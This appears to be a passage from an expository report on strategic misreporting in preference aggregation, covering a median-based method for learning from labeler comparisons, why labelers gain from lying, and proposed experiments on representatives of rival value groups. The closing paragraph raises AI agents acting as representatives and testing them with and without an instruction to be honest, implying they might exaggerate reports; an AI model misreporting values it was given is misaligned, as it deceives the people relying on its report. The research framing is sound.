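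When the condition holds and the estimates are exact, the best behaviour sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on each feature, so how strongly people care has no effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best possible average as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, but the proof relies on the median weight being close to the average. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to its minimum however many labelers there are.

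Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are never exact. A labeler's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also be informative about every way the system might behave, including behaviour that only a misreport would cause. Adding labelers brings the median closer to the average but magnifies the effect of estimation errors. Apart from slowly growing terms, doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the effect of those errors constant.

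Other researchers have proposed paying labelers for honesty, often with versions of the VCG payments, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. They prove theorems about what labelers could gain, but did not test whether real labelers try to gain it.

### From these studies to representatives of value systems

None of these experiments had representatives report the values of rival moral or political groups to a normalization rule. The business students who manipulated the draft are perhaps the closest human comparison, because they cared about the outcome and their reports affected it. Representatives would have more time and help than laboratory voters, so they are less likely to report honestly just because manipulation is hard to calculate.

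French voters' preference for expressing their views over influencing the result suggests that people exaggerate less, but it may not apply to someone who reports on behalf of others. A group's members may welcome exaggeration if they judge their representative by the result. But if the report is public, they might object when the representative puts an option they value highly at the bottom.

Experimenters could study representatives by assigning values to the parties they represent. Kube and Puppe (2009) used a suitable design to study manipulation of the Borda count. They attached a fixed payment to each option for each player and told one player what the others preferred. Replacing the Borda count with a range or variance rule would let experimenters measure how far a representative's report departs from the assigned values, and how much this depends on knowing the rivals' preferences.

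With human representatives, the set-up would leave out something important, because money can't reproduce a commitment to a religion or a political cause. The set-up is closer to how an AI representative would work in practice, since it might receive its party's values as written instructions. Experimenters could also run the same negotiation with AI agents many times, with and without an instruction to be honest. This is difficult with people because they remember earlier rounds.
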